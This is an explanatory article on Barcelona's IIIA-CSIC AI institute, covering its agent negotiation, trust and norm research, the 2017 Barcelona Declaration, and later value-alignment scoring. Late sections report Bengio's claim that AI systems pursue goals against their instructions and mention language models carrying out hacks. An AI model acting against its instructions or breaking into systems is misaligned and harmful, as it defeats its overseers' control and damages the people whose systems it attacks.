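# The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) near Barcelona: the 2017 Barcelona Declaration and research on value-aligned AI

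## The institute, its history and its research on rules and agreement

The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, known as IIIA from its initials in Catalan and Spanish, is a public research centre of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC). It is on the campus of the Autonomous University of Barcelona in Bellaterra, near Barcelona. Its staff work on machine learning, logic, and systems in which many programs and people interact. The institute's research on human values grew mainly out of its work on these systems. In 2017 it co-organised the meeting that produced the Barcelona Declaration, a short statement on how to develop and use AI.

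The institute began in 1985 as a small AI group at CSIC's Centre for Advanced Studies in Blanes, a fishing town on the Catalan coast. Sources disagree about when the group became an institute. A 2014 survey by Ramon López de Mántaras, one of the institute's founding generation, gives 1991, while IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2024* gives 1994. The date of the move from Blanes to Bellaterra is clearer, and Sierra gives it as 1994 in *Message from the Director*.

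López de Mántaras directed the institute before Carles Sierra, a specialist in multi-agent systems. Sierra has held the post since 2019, according to The Org's directory profile *Carles Sierra*, and was still director in July 2026, when CSIC (2026) listed the contributors to its artificial intelligence strategy. He received the 2019 ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award, according to AIhub's *Carles Sierra*, and IIIA-CSIC announced that he had received the Donald E. Walker Distinguished Service Award of the 2025 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

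In its own report, the institute counted 97 full-time staff for 2024 and described a community of more than a hundred, while CSIC (2026) counted 75 people for 2025: 30 researchers, 8 researchers in training, 32 technical staff and 5 administrators. The difference probably comes more from how people were counted than from departures, since the institute describes steady growth. The 2024 budget was about €4.9 million, up by roughly a quarter in three years, and research projects accounted for 58% of it. Because the institute depends so heavily on project funding, its research follows its funders' calls to some extent, and the European Commission and the Spanish science ministry have both paid for work on values.

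The institute has three research departments. In 2024 Jesús Cerquides headed Learning Systems, Jordi Levy headed Logic and Reasoning, and Marco Schorlemmer headed Multiagent Systems. Cerquides has since become an adviser in CSIC's presidency, and Spain's official gazette published the appointment in September (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026). Most of the people in the rest of this history belong to Multiagent Systems.

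### Agents, norms and values

Suppose the parents at a school share an app for finding someone to pick up a child when work runs late. Each parent's phone has a program that sends requests, reads those from other families and answers them within limits the parent has set. The parents and the programs are all *agents* because each perceives its surroundings and chooses actions. Together they form a *multi-agent system*, a setting in which agents' actions affect one another.

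The parents agree that anyone who has asked for three pickups must do one before asking again. This is a *norm*, a rule that permits, forbids or requires an action, or attaches a reward or penalty to it. They adopted it to promote fairness. Fairness is a *value*, a standard by which people judge actions and states of the world. *Value alignment* is the degree to which the norm, or the behaviour under it, serves the value. How well this norm serves fairness is debatable, because it spreads the driving evenly but shuts out a parent who works nights and can never return the favour.

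The app could enforce this rule perfectly without representing fairness at all. *Value-aware AI* would require the app to represent fairness explicitly, use it to choose whom to ask, and be able to explain the choice in those terms, for example by saying that it asked this family because the other had driven twice that week.

The institute's older research dealt with agents and norms and contributed little on values. It examined how agents with different interests and no common owner can reach an agreement and keep it. The methods for this are collectively called *agreement technologies*. The institute itself connects them to values. It describes its project on value-awareness engineering, which Nardine Osman led from 2022, as building on moral philosophy and agreement technologies.

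### How an agent bargains

A program that bargains for its owner has to decide what to offer, when to concede, and when to accept, without knowing the other side's limits. In 1998 Sierra, with Peyman Faratin and Nicholas Jennings in London, published *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, whose model became a standard starting point for automated negotiation.

The agent first needs a way to score a deal. It gives each issue under negotiation a score between 0 and 1, multiplies each score by a weight for how much the issue matters, and adds up the results. For example, a buyer of a second-hand bicycle hopes to pay €100, will go no higher than €200, and gives price a weight of 0.7 and quick delivery a weight of 0.3. The seller offers the bicycle for €160, delivered today. The price scores 0.4 and the delivery 1, so the offer scores 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58.

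The agent accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much as the counter-offer the agent is about to make. If the buyer is about to propose €130 with delivery tomorrow, which scores 0.64, it refuses the seller's offer and makes that proposal. A few rounds later, the buyer's next proposal has risen to €145 and scores only 0.535, so the buyer accepts the seller's offer if it still stands.

What remains is the pace of concession. In the simplest family of tactics it depends on the clock. For a buyer with a deadline *T*, the price offered at time *t* is

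price(*t*) = minimum + (*t*/*T*)^(1/β) × (maximum − minimum)

The number β determines how the buyer's concessions are spread over time. With β = 1 the buyer concedes at a constant rate and offers €150 halfway to the deadline. With β = 0.2 the buyer has reached only €103 by then and makes most of its concessions near the end. Researchers call this style Boulware, after an American executive known for take-it-or-leave-it offers. With β = 5 the buyer is already at €187 by the halfway point. All three reach €200 at the deadline. Other tactics respond to dwindling resources, such as the number of sellers left, or copy the opponent, so that when a seller lowers the price by 5%, the buyer raises its offer by 5%. An agent can mix tactics, weight them differently for different issues, and change the mixture during the negotiation.

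Later work at the institute has simplified this. Dave de Jonge's MiCRO strategy uses neither a concession curve nor a model of the opponent. The agent ranks every possible deal from best to worst for itself and opens with the best. Whenever the other side makes a new offer, the agent goes one step down its own list; otherwise it repeats an old proposal. A weakness of this design is that a step down the list can lose one side far more value than the other, if one has many deals of nearly equal worth and the other has only a few good ones. The institute's 2024 publications include de Jonge's study of the strategy's theoretical properties, work on Attila, a program that negotiates in the board game Diplomacy by explicit search and reasoning, and a study of autonomous vehicles that negotiate their way through road junctions.

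All of these agents are designed to get good deals for their owners. An agent's score for a deal reflects fairness to the weaker party only if a designer includes it, and the 1998 model does not specify how much weight fairness should have. This is one reason why a theory of how agents reach agreement did not already provide a theory of values.

### Trust and reputation

Agents that make agreements need a way to judge whether the other side will keep them. In the early 2000s, Jordi Sabater-Mir and Sierra developed ReGreT, a model that combines an agent's past dealings and the reports of others into a single trust score. Sabater-Mir is listed as a tenured scientist in the institute's staff list, *Personal y estudiantes*.

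The agent starts with its direct experience. After each deal, it compares what the partner promised with what the partner delivered and records a rating between −1 and +1. It then averages the ratings, giving recent ones more weight. Suppose a neighbour has done three school pickups, rated 0.8, then 0.6, then −0.4 after arriving very late. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the average is 0.13, compared with 0.33 for a plain average. This weighting helps the agent keep up with partners whose behaviour changes, but it can judge a usually reliable partner harshly after one recent lapse.

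Three ratings are thin evidence, so the agent also estimates how far to rely on its own average. This reliability, a number between 0 and 1, rises with the number of dealings up to a level at which the agent knows the partner well, and falls when the ratings are scattered. It then decides how much room to leave for reputation:

trust = reliability × direct experience + (1 − reliability) × reputation

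If the reliability is 0.3 and the neighbour's reputation among other families is 0.7, the trust score is about 0.53. Reputation matters less as dealings accumulate.

The agent estimates a partner's reputation from several sources. Witnesses report their experience, and the agent weights each report by the witness's credibility, which it judges from past accuracy or from social ties. A competitor's complaint, for example, counts for less. When witnesses are lacking, the agent can use the reputation of the people the partner associates with, or the partner's role in the system. Sabater-Mir and Sierra also saw that friends who repeat the same story don't provide independent evidence, so their model uses the network of social relations to pick witnesses who are less likely to be repeating one another.

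Repage, a later model that Sabater-Mir built with Mario Paolucci and Rosaria Conte in Rome, separates *image* from *reputation*, which ReGreT merges. Image is what an agent believes about someone, and reputation is what the agent believes people are saying about them. A parent can tell others that a certain driver is said to be careless without believing it, and takes on less responsibility than by calling the driver careless directly. A system that treats every report as a sincere judgement will misinterpret such remarks.

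The institute built uHelp, an app that uses trust scores to search a user's social network for volunteers whom the user has reason to trust with a given task, such as a school pickup. But a score is only as good as the ratings used to calculate it, and each rating reflects the rater's own standard of good conduct. Someone who values punctuality most and someone who values kindness to children most will rate the same driver differently, and combining their ratings into one score hides that disagreement.

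### From the fish market to conscientious design

Negotiation and trust both leave agents to protect their own interests. Pablo Noriega instead worked on the setting in which they meet. His 1997 doctoral thesis, *Agent-Mediated Auctions: The Fishmarket Metaphor*, used as its model the fish market of Blanes, the town the institute had left three years earlier. In that market, the auctioneer lowers the price until a buyer calls a stop. The market relies on many conventions that determine who may enter, who may speak and when, what a bid commits the bidder to, and what happens to a buyer who cannot pay. Noriega built these conventions into software so that programs as well as people could take part.

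Noriega, Sierra and others at the institute generalised the idea into *electronic institutions*. A designer divides an activity into scenes, such as admission, auction and settlement, and specifies which roles may take part in each, which messages a participant may send at every point, and what obligations follow. Each agent talks to the others through a program called a governor, which passes on only permitted messages. The rules apply to what an agent does, so the designer does not need to know how it works inside, which is useful when the software's origin and purpose are unknown.

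However, a governor that blocks every forbidden move makes violation impossible, which is right for a bid without funds but wrong for much of social life, where people sometimes have good reason to break a rule and answer for it afterwards. Many norms are also hard to translate into permitted messages, and no filter of this kind can tell whether a comment is insulting. The institute has since approached that problem through machine learning. Thiago Freitas dos Santos's 2024 thesis, which Osman and Schorlemmer supervised, develops systems that learn from examples what an online community counts as a violation, adapt as the community's view changes, and show users which features led to the decision.

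From about 2014 Noriega, with Julian Padget, Harko Verhagen and Mark d'Inverno, widened the subject to what they call *socio-cognitive technical systems*, online spaces where people and software agents interact under explicit rules, such as a marketplace, a multiplayer game or the school app. They ask designers to consider three aspects of such a system: the part of the world it concerns, the institution that sets the rules, and the technology that runs it. Problems arise when these don't match. If the app records a pickup as done when the driver taps a button, but the child is still at the gate, the technology no longer matches the world, and the rule about taking turns rewards the wrong person.

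Their 2016 manifesto for *conscientious design* adds a moral demand with three parts to this framework. *Thoroughness* is technical quality, meaning that the system does what its designers intended and withstands faults and misuse. *Mindfulness* concerns the individual user, who should be able to understand the system and what it does with personal data. *Responsibility* concerns everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, and also covers who is accountable for harm. In the school app, designers would catch the false pickup by checking for thoroughness and would consider the parent who works nights as part of their responsibility.

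At this point, values enter the institute's work on rules as something a designer must consider from the start. The manifesto lists topics to reflect on but gives no procedure for choosing between two sets of rules when one is kinder to users and the other fairer to outsiders, so two conscientious teams could reach opposite answers. To compare rules, a designer needs a measure of how well each serves a value, and the institute's researchers later set out to define one.

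### WeNet and norms for a varied community

WeNet, a European Union project that started in 2019 under the University of Trento, gave the institute a chance to have ordinary users work with norms. IIIA-CSIC sums the project up as "AI for inclusion & diversity". Its premise was that online platforms tend to connect people with others like themselves, although a person who needs help is often better helped by someone with different skills or experience. The project built a platform for developers to create apps that take these differences into account.

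In the student pilots, the app was a chatbot. A student typed a question, and the platform used profiles of other students' skills, interests and habits to decide who should receive it. The institute's team worked on the rules for that decision. Osman, Sierra and colleagues described the approach in *Empowering Users in Online Open Communities* (2021), whose main idea is that users should have a say in the rules that govern their interactions. Some norms apply to the whole community, such as a ban on flooding others with requests. Others reflect one user's preferences, such as receiving no messages after ten at night, or cover a single request, which the sender may want to keep from close friends.

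A norm is diversity-aware when it refers to how people resemble or differ from one another. A student stuck on a statistics problem might ask for someone from another department, and a student with a personal worry might ask for someone with a similar background. The platform would first remove the people a norm rules out, then rank the rest by the requested similarity or difference, and pass the question on. This process can support inclusion, but a user who may filter by background can also use it to avoid a minority. The community's norms therefore have to limit what individual norms may say, and someone has to decide where to set that limit.

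The project's data were also used to test its premise. Lakmal Meegahapola and colleagues trained models to infer a person's mood from phone-sensor records and repeated short questionnaires, collected from 678 students in eight countries, including Denmark, Mongolia and Paraguay. Models trained in some countries did poorly when applied to another. The best results came from models trained within one country and partly adapted to the individual. This is good evidence that a system built on one population can fail another, which gives a platform reason to attend to diversity. The study provides no evidence about the norms themselves, because it did not compare communities with and without them or examine whether students who could set their own rules got better help.

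### Partners and networks

The institute belongs to AIHUB, CSIC's network of groups engaged in basic AI research, and to AIRA, the Catalan government's alliance of AI research groups. It also joined two of the large European networks that ran from 2020 to 2024, TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net. TAILOR worked on trustworthy AI that combines learning, reasoning and optimisation. Linköping University coordinated it, and Sierra led the institute's part. HumanE-AI-Net worked on human-centric AI, with the German research centre DFKI as coordinator and Cerquides as the institute's lead. IIIA-CSIC lists each network at about €12 million, which must be the whole consortium's budget, since it is more than twice what the institute spends in a year. The institute also takes part in the Barcelona unit of ELLIS, a European network for machine learning, and Sierra presided over the European Association for Artificial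 Intelligence from 2020 to 2024. VALE, a much smaller workshop on value engineering in AI, is the gathering closest to the institute's work on values. It first met in 2023 alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Kraków, and Osman edited its proceedings with Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher. At the second edition, in Santiago de Compostela in 2024, Manel Rodríguez Soto, Osman, Sierra and colleagues presented the design of a user study to establish what the principles of bioethics mean in practice.

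## The 2017 Barcelona Declaration and what became of its eight points

In March 2017 Luc Steels, a research professor at Barcelona's Institute of Evolutionary Biology, and Ramon López de Mántaras, then director of IIIA, convened a two-day meeting on AI at CosmoCaixa, a science museum in the city. At the end, Steels presented the Barcelona Declaration for the Proper Development and Usage of Artificial Intelligence in Europe, and most of the participants signed it. The Barcelona Declaration on Open Research Information, which another group launched in 2024, is unrelated.

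### The meeting at CosmoCaixa

The meeting was part of B·Debate, a series of scientific debates run by Biocat, a Catalan life-sciences body, and the "la Caixa" Foundation. Steels and López de Mántaras (2018) give the fullest account of it in *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence*, where they also credit the support of IIIA, the Institute of Evolutionary Biology and ICREA, the Catalan institution behind Steels's professorship. The institute has called the Declaration "IIIA-led", which overstates its role, since one of the two organisers and most of the backers came from elsewhere.

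On 7 March the participants met for a small workshop. Marcello Pelillo of Venice and Hector Geffner of Pompeu Fabra University opened a discussion of whether AI was ready for large-scale use. The political scientist Camilo Cristancho and the constitutional lawyer Antoni Roig opened another on its effects on society. A wider range of people spoke at the public day that followed. Carme Torras, a roboticist and novelist, spoke on AI in fiction; Francesca Rossi of Padua on safe development; and Francesca Bria, Barcelona's technology commissioner, on the democratic city. Others covered language processing, machine learning and the spread of rumours online.

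The organisers thought that social scientists, lawyers and consultants, mostly in Britain and the United States, had dominated the debate, and they wanted European researchers and developers to have a say. Sources differ on who wrote the text. Biocat's *Global experts agree on declaration for proper use and development* credits the assembled experts with the drafting, while B·Debate's *Inteligencia artificial* (2017) describes a proposal that the two organisers promoted and the meeting agreed on. Steels and López de Mántaras probably arrived with a draft, since two days is a short time to write eight detailed points from scratch. It is also hard to judge how much support the text had, because their 2018 paper directs readers to an online list of signatories but gives neither a number nor names.

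The eight points cover scope, investment, prudence, reliability, accountability, identity, autonomy and the maintenance of human knowledge.

### Knowledge-based and data-driven AI

Under scope, the signatories divide AI into two kinds, and much of the rest of the text depends on this division. In *knowledge-based AI*, developers build software from the concepts and rules that people can report using to solve a problem. *Data-driven AI*, or machine learning, extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data.

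A bank that wants to automate its loan decisions could use a knowledge-based or a data-driven system. For a knowledge-based system, developers would interview loan officers and write down rules, such as refusing anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income. If the system refuses an applicant whose repayments would be 45% of income, it can display the rule it applied. For a data-driven system, developers would train a neural network on thousands of past loans, adjusting its numerical parameters until its predictions matched who had repaid. The network may predict repayment better than the rules do, but its refusals come from a long calculation in which no single number corresponds to a reason.

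The accountability point addresses this difficulty. The signatories wanted people to receive an explanation of a decision in language they understand, and to be able to challenge it with reasoned arguments. They thought that making sense of a network's parameters would probably take a combination of both kinds of AI. The network has the predictive power, but an applicant can only argue about concepts such as income and debts, which are what a knowledge-based system is built from.

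In 2018 Steels and López de Mántaras described in more detail what makes a good explanation. It should justify the decision, which a bare record of the computer's steps does not do. It should also be *contrastive*, giving the reason for this outcome instead of another, and *selective*, keeping to the features that mattered most. For the loan, the explanation might be, "We refused because repayments would take 45% of your income, and at 40% we would have approved." To produce the last part, a system needs *counterfactual* reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if the facts had been different. They saw that knowledge-based systems need this too, since a printout of two hundred rules does little to explain a decision.

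The machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi, quoted by B·Debate, questioned whether opacity matters, pointing out that people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. Pelillo thought some decisions, such as a judge's, still call for reasons. The comparison supports his view, because judges have to give reasons even though nobody can inspect their brains. But a judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and software that explains a network's decision in familiar concepts could likewise give a plausible reason that played no part in the calculation. The Declaration's signatories proposed no way to check whether such explanations are accurate.

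### The main demands and what exists in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, addresses many of the same issues as the declaration. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including many of those used for hiring, lending and policing. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

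On reliability, the signatories argued that a good score on a test set differs from good performance in real conditions. They wanted a European agency, or a network of national ones, to validate AI applications before wide use. The declaration states that the European Parliament had already decided to create such an agency, but Parliament had only recommended it to the Commission, as the 2018 paper correctly states, and the agency was never created. Under the Act, a company must assess a high-risk system before selling it, but for most of the listed uses it may do this itself. López de Mántaras wanted a stricter check. In an interview during the Covid-19 pandemic, Barcelona City Council's *A good artificial intelligence system would anticipate the outbreak*, he called for an equivalent of the roadworthiness test for algorithms, which would be of little use if companies could test their own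 systems. Companies still face pressure to release early. Michael Wooldridge, an AI professor at Oxford, warned that they were rushing out products before anyone fully understood their flaws, according to Sample (2026), in *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*.

The law comes closer to the Declaration in its rules on explanations. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, already lets people contest many decisions that a machine makes alone. But the signatories wanted accountability to be a precondition for deployment, so that a system unable to explain its decisions would stay off the market. Article 86 instead requires the organisation using the system to provide the explanation,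 which it can do after the decision is made.

Lawmakers have met the demand on identity more fully than any other. The signatories were worried about chatbots that pose as people to spread falsehoods or extort money. They proposed that users should always know when they are dealing with a machine and be able to trace whoever is responsible for it. A year later, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants to book tables and said "uh" to sound human. After a backlash, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to build systems that tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic content in a form that machines can detect, similar to the watermarking the signatories suggested. However, Article 50 does not require anyone to name the person behind a chatbot,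 and fraudsters are unlikely to comply with any of its rules.

The signatories asked for investment on a scale to match the challenge, for the benefit of all European regions, and for laboratories to receive structural funding instead of money tied to projects. They also wanted shared resources, such as collections of text in Europe's smaller languages. The sums have grown. In 2018 Steels and López de Mántaras welcomed a European call for proposals worth €20 million. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The institute itself, however, still depends mainly on project money rather than structural funding.

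### Prudence, autonomy and human knowledge

The remaining points are harder to compare with a law. Under prudence, the signatories ask for honesty about what AI can do and a clearer account of what each kind of AI needs to work: available experts for knowledge-based systems, and good data and well-chosen algorithms for data-driven ones.

Steels and López de Mántaras illustrate the lack of prudence with a 2017 Facebook experiment in which programs learning to negotiate drifted into garbled English. Newspapers reported that robots had invented a secret language and that their makers had shut them down in alarm, although the researchers had never mentioned stopping for that reason. Steels and López de Mántaras argue more broadly in the paper that observers read too much into what AI systems do. A program may appear to deceive without having any goal of deceiving. López de Mántaras has relied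 on this argument ever since.

On autonomy, the signatories want clear rules that developers can build into autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, and they want it to be clear who is responsible when those systems fail. The 2018 paper describes two approaches. Governments can write rules for developers, as Germany did for autonomous cars. The German rules put saving a life before avoiding damage to property, forbid discrimination between lives, and require that it always be clear whether the human or the machine is responsible. Alternatively, developers can give the system itself the means to make moral decisions. Steels and López de Mántaras thought this second approach needed much deeper work before anyone could use it, and the institute's technical research on values is an attempt at that work.

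The last point defends human expertise. The signatories argue that both kinds of AI depend on it, since one models experts and the other learns from records of what people do. They conclude that companies that replace staff with AI are making a serious mistake. The 2018 paper adds a study of breast cancer diagnosis in which a pathologist had an error rate of 3.4% and a deep-learning system 7.5%, but the two together only 0.52%. A combination can do this well only if the two mostly err on different cases. The result therefore supports combining people and AI in tasks where that is true, but it does not show that people will keep adding something as systems improve.

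### Documented influence

Nearly all the evidence that the Declaration influenced policy comes from its two organisers, Steels and López de Mántaras. They report that it came up at a Brussels hearing of the European Political Strategy Centre, then the Commission's in-house think tank, and that speakers in parliamentary hearings cited its recommendations. As evidence of the parliamentary citations, they point to a Belgian Senate session of 24 May 2018, which opened an inquiry into the digital society. If they are right, some policymakers knew the text, but this does not show that they acted on it.

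They also write that the Declaration gave "additional impetus" to initiatives in the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and Britain, but the support for this is thin. Their reference for Belgium is a volume that Steels edited, and the one for Denmark is a Microsoft report. They write only that the €20 million call was in line with what the Declaration had proposed. The press release from the publisher, IOS Press, *Guiding the smart growth of artificial intelligence* (2018), less carefully describes the funding "as called for in the Declaration", which a reader could easily take to mean that the Declaration led to it.

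The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI are the most likely place to find a legacy of the Barcelona Declaration. They require, among other things, technical robustness, transparency, human oversight and accountability, which all have some counterpart in the Declaration. But in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), who coordinated the 52 experts responsible for the guidelines, traces their starting point to a statement by the Commission's own ethics advisers. Her examples of earlier private efforts include the Asilomar principles and the Montreal Declaration, but not the Barcelona Declaration. They are only examples, so the omission proves little. Still, the same ideas were widespread by 2017, which is enough to explain the overlap. The guidelines also include requirements on privacy and non-discrimination, neither of which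 has its own point in the Declaration.

### López de Mántaras on the risks of AI

In 2017 the signatories placed some of the worries about AI overtaking humans "more in the domain of science fiction than reality". The 2018 paper attributes the fear of a takeover to figures such as Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and says researchers consider it far-fetched. It raises concerns about problems that were already occurring: algorithms that polarise public debate, unfair screening of job applicants, and parole decisions that nobody could explain. Speakers at its authors' own meeting had been less sure about the role of algorithms in polarisation. According to B·Debate, Cornelius Puschmann saw no reason for excessive concern about "filter bubbles", in which algorithms show people only what fits their existing views, and Walter Quattrociocchi said it was still a matter of debate whether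 algorithms or human habits created them.

López de Mántaras kept to this position. In *AI*, an editorial written around 2020 for a Catalan magazine's special issue, López de Mántaras, Sierra and Almeda called the assumptions behind superintelligence extremely unlikely, though not impossible. They thought human-level general AI was very far away because nobody knew how to give machines common sense. They did support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In the Barcelona City Council interview, López de Mántaras said that Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for keeping control of future machines, however intelligent, bordered on science fiction.

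Chatbots have not changed his mind. In his talk *The problem of anthropomorphizing artificial intelligence*, he compared the impression that a language model understands to an optical illusion, which persists even when the viewer knows it is false. He warned that people might hand over decisions they should keep, and that convincing fakes might weaken trust in journalism, courts and democracy. In *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?*, López de Mántaras (2026) again set out to question what he regards as an exaggerated view of AI's potential.

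His view of the remedy has changed. The Declaration was a code of conduct that appealed to companies to invest, and the editorial of about 2020 left open whether AI needed regulation. By 2026 he wanted governments to break up the largest technology companies, and he accused the EU of giving in to lobbyists when it delayed the AI Act. These remarks appear in Forgenex's *Generative AI is an energy and cognitive dead end* (2026), a technology vendor's adaptation of a ComputerWorld interview, so the exact wording may not be his. He also says there that business has already crossed every red line, on autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and the manipulation of information, and he recommends *neuro-symbolic* AI, a newer name for the combination of data-driven and knowledge-based methods that the Declaration favoured.

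### "Far-fetched" and "far outstrips" in 2026

The statement that researchers find a takeover far-fetched was already too sweeping when it appeared. Smuha recalls that the EU's experts, and the people who commented on their first draft in the winter of 2018–19, were sharply divided over whether to include concerns about artificial general intelligence. The statement is wrong as a description of the field in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, warned in May that machines with goals of their own could cause human extinction within ten years. By September the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to Portillo (2026) in *Un experto en IA explica en Onda Cero el objetivo*.

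Other experts in Spain hold views similar to López de Mántaras's. Cristian Canton, who leads AI research at the national supercomputing centre, told del Castillo (2026), in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, that the real risk was misuse by people with bad intentions. In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, three other Spanish experts described talk of extinction as a smokescreen for present problems. Companies may well benefit from this distraction. García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, found this suspicion in the media coverage they studied, but also found people who play down the risks and try to discredit those who warn of them. A company's motive for giving a warning does not affect whether the warning is true, and Bengio's argument does not depend on the companies.

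Bengio said on a World Economic Forum podcast that AI systems have goals nobody gave them, which go against their instructions. López de Mántaras's better reply would be that this repeats the mistake from the Facebook story, where observers saw intentions in what was only behaviour. He may be right about what happens inside the machine, but that is less reassuring about the risk, because a system that breaks into a computer does the same damage whether or not it has intentions. Although the experts in Agencia SINC's report are critical of the extinction story, they demanded that the law treat recent hacks by language models as cybercrimes and hold the developers liable.

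The other claim, that human expertise "far outstrips" AI in almost any area, has aged worse. The signatories thought people had a particular advantage in cases unlike anything in a system's training data. An unsolved mathematical problem is such a case, at least in that there is no solution to learn from. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. By December, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

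López de Mántaras would presumably reply that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check every step, and that ordinary work is messier. That is partly true. On a test made up of real freelance projects, evaluators rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at least as good as a professional's in 41.3% of cases, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), so the professional still did better in most. But when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test thirteen months earlier, the best system had managed only 2.5%. He could also take some satisfaction in how the mathematical proofs came about. Learned models found them, and proof checkers, which are symbolic software in the tradition of knowledge-based AI, confirmed them. This is roughly the kind of hybrid the Declaration recommended, although the learned models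 did most of the discovering.

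## Scoring and choosing rules by the values they serve

In *Value alignment* (2021), Sierra, Osman and colleagues proposed a way to calculate how well a rule serves a value, which the manifesto for conscientious design had lacked. They had first presented it at a workshop in 2019. The colleagues were Noriega, Sabater-Mir and Antoni Perelló-Moragues, so the work drew on the institute's earlier research on institutions and trust.

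### How the model scores a norm

The model describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. It represents a value by giving each ordered pair of states a number from −1 to 1, which measures how much a particular person, judging by that value alone, prefers the second state to the first. A norm changes which states actions lead to. For example, receiving a €2,000 salary makes a worker €2,000 richer without taxes, but €1,600 richer under a norm that taxes income at 20%.

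A path is a sequence of steps from state to state. The alignment of a norm *n* with a value *v* is the average preference over all the steps of all the paths that are possible under the norm. There are usually too many paths to list, so a program samples *x* of them at random, each *l* steps long:

alignment(*n*, *v*) = (sum of the preferences for every step of every sampled path) / (*x* × *l*)

A positive result means the norm tends to lead to states the person prefers, and a negative result means it leads away from them.

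Sierra and colleagues tried this on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 6. If both defect, each gets 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The game repeats, and the state of the world is the two players' running totals. The researchers measured inequality by dividing the gap between the totals by the larger total. The more a step lowers this ratio, the more someone who values equality prefers it.

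They compared three norms: no tax, a graduated tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and a flat tax of one third. In the table's example, both players cooperate in the first round and one defects in the second. The table gives the defector's preference for the second step under four definitions of equality that the paper considers.

| Norm | Totals before and after | Equality | Equality, if I also gain | My gain, if equality holds | My gain only |
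|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | (6, 6) to (15, 6) | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Graduated tax | (3, 3) to (7, 3) | −0.57 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Flat tax | (4, 4) to (10, 4) | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Under the plain definition, the graduated tax does the least harm. The flat tax makes no difference because it leaves the ratio between the two totals unchanged as it shrinks them. The graduated tax ranks last for a player who cares only about personal gain and so values equality in name only.

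The simulations sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds, and their results mostly agree. Whenever one player always made the same move and the other chose at random, the graduated tax scored best on plain equality and the other two norms tied. Players with either of the two mixed definitions usually had no favourite, but preferred the graduated tax when their opponent always defected. Players who cared only about their own gain never ranked either tax above no tax.

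Two of the reported results do not follow from the printed formulas. When both players chose at random, Sierra and colleagues found no norm preferable. They explained that such players remain equal, but this is true only on average. In a single game one player usually gets ahead by luck, and the graduated tax should narrow that gap too. In some runs, having no tax also scored higher than the flat tax for a player who cares only about gain, even though that player's score is a ratio that a flat tax cannot change. Sampling error or starting totals above zero might explain this.

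### Limits of the score

The formula weights every step equally, as if all were equally likely, and the players in the simulations don't respond to the norms. This leaves out the main reason for having norms, which is to change what people do. Under the graduated tax, each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation, the same as from mutual defection. Real players would lose much of their reason to cooperate, but the norm's score would not fall. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that assuming equal likelihood is unrealistic and leave the effects of that assumption to later work.

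A less obvious problem with the plain equality measure is that only the first and last states of a path affect its score. Each step's preference is the inequality before it minus the inequality after it, so the intermediate values cancel when a program adds up the steps. A game in which one player takes everything for five rounds and the other takes everything for the next five scores the same as a game with equal totals throughout. Because the players start with equal totals, no norm can score above zero.

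*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023), a paper from Oxford, adapts the model to a self-driving car and shows a similar effect. The norm "always drive slow" keeps the car safe and scores 0 for safety, because the car's level of safety doesn't change. "Drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. This ranking is sensible, but a norm that prevents every accident gets the same score as one that has no bearing on safety. Barez and Torr also say that nobody had yet tested their version empirically.

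### Players who choose their strategies

In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2020) studied players who choose strategies to serve their values. They defined an *alignment equilibrium* as a set of strategies in which no player could serve their own value better by changing only their own strategy. This adapts the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which players pursue the highest payoff. They also scored equality by its level after each round instead of by how much it changed, so prolonged inequality now lowers the score.

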